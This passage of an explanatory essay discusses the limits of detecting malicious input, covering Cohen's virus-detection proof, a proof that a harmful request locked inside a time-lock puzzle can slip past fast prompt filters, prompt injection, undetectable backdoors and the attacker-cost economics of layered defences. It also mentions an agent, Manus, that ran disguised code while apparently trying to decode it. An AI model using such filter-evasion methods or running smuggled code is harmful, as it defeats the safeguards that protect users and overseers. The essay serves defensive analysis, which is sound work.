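Cohen's proof assumes that the detector must always finish, never make a mistake in either direction and handle any program. A detector can exist if it gives up any one of these requirements. For example, a detector that flags every program never misses a virus, but it is useless. A company that allows only approved programs to run also accepts many false positives, and often finds them tolerable. Cohen's result therefore doesn't limit how low a detector's error rates can be on the files a company receives.

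In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved a comparable limit for prompt filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A filter normally gets less computing time than the model it protects, because matching the model would double the computation for every answer. The proof exploits this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps and that extra computers can't speed up.

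Suppose the filter has one second for each prompt, the model has 60, and solving a puzzle takes 30. An attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the request, but no filter limited to one second can distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The result depends on the cryptography being secure and on the filter being much faster than the model. It also shows only that a filter can't protect models that will solve the puzzle and act on what they find. A triage model that gives a one-word answer about a log line may never do that, but an agent that can run code might, since Manus ran disguised code while apparently trying to decode it. A pipeline can also avoid the problem by removing outsiders' text instead of checking it, but this loses evidence.

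Neither proof is needed to explain today's failures, because plain sentences still mislead language models and detectors miss them even when attackers use no cryptography. The UK National Cyber Security Centre was referring to these ordinary attacks when it warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be properly mitigated. According to Help Net Security's summary of the warning, defenders can at best make such attacks less likely or less harmful.

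That judgement is about current language models, and could change with a different kind of model. It is compatible with guarantees about what an agent does, such as CaMeL's. But nobody has a comparable guarantee for the verdict itself, and some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

### Raising the attacker's cost

An imperfect defence can still be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences should be judged by how much harder they make attacks in practice, which they measured by the number of bytes changed.

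Money is a more useful measure. If each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. An attack is worth making when

$$pV > c,$$

where $V$ is what a success is worth. Suppose an attempt costs $2. With the related layers, which miss 4% of attacks, a success costs $50, and with independent layers, which miss 0.1%, it costs $2,000. These averages assume a fresh attack each time. An attacker who finds one that works can reuse it until the company notices, so logging and quick fixes also affect the price.

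The strongest objection is that $c$, the cost of an attempt, is falling. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but AI agents can now cheaply examine everybody's old systems and custom software. In its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, CISA says that it has responded to numerous incidents involving such agents, and that they use the same techniques as before, but faster and against more organisations. If an attempt costs 2 cents instead of $2, even the independent layers raise the cost of a success to only $20.

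Better detection alone may not keep up with that. The owner can also raise $c$ by limiting how often outsiders can test the pipeline and hiding its verdicts from them. Lowering $V$ is more dependable because it doesn't rely on attempts being expensive. Roth recommends removing every service, credential and connection that the company can't justify.
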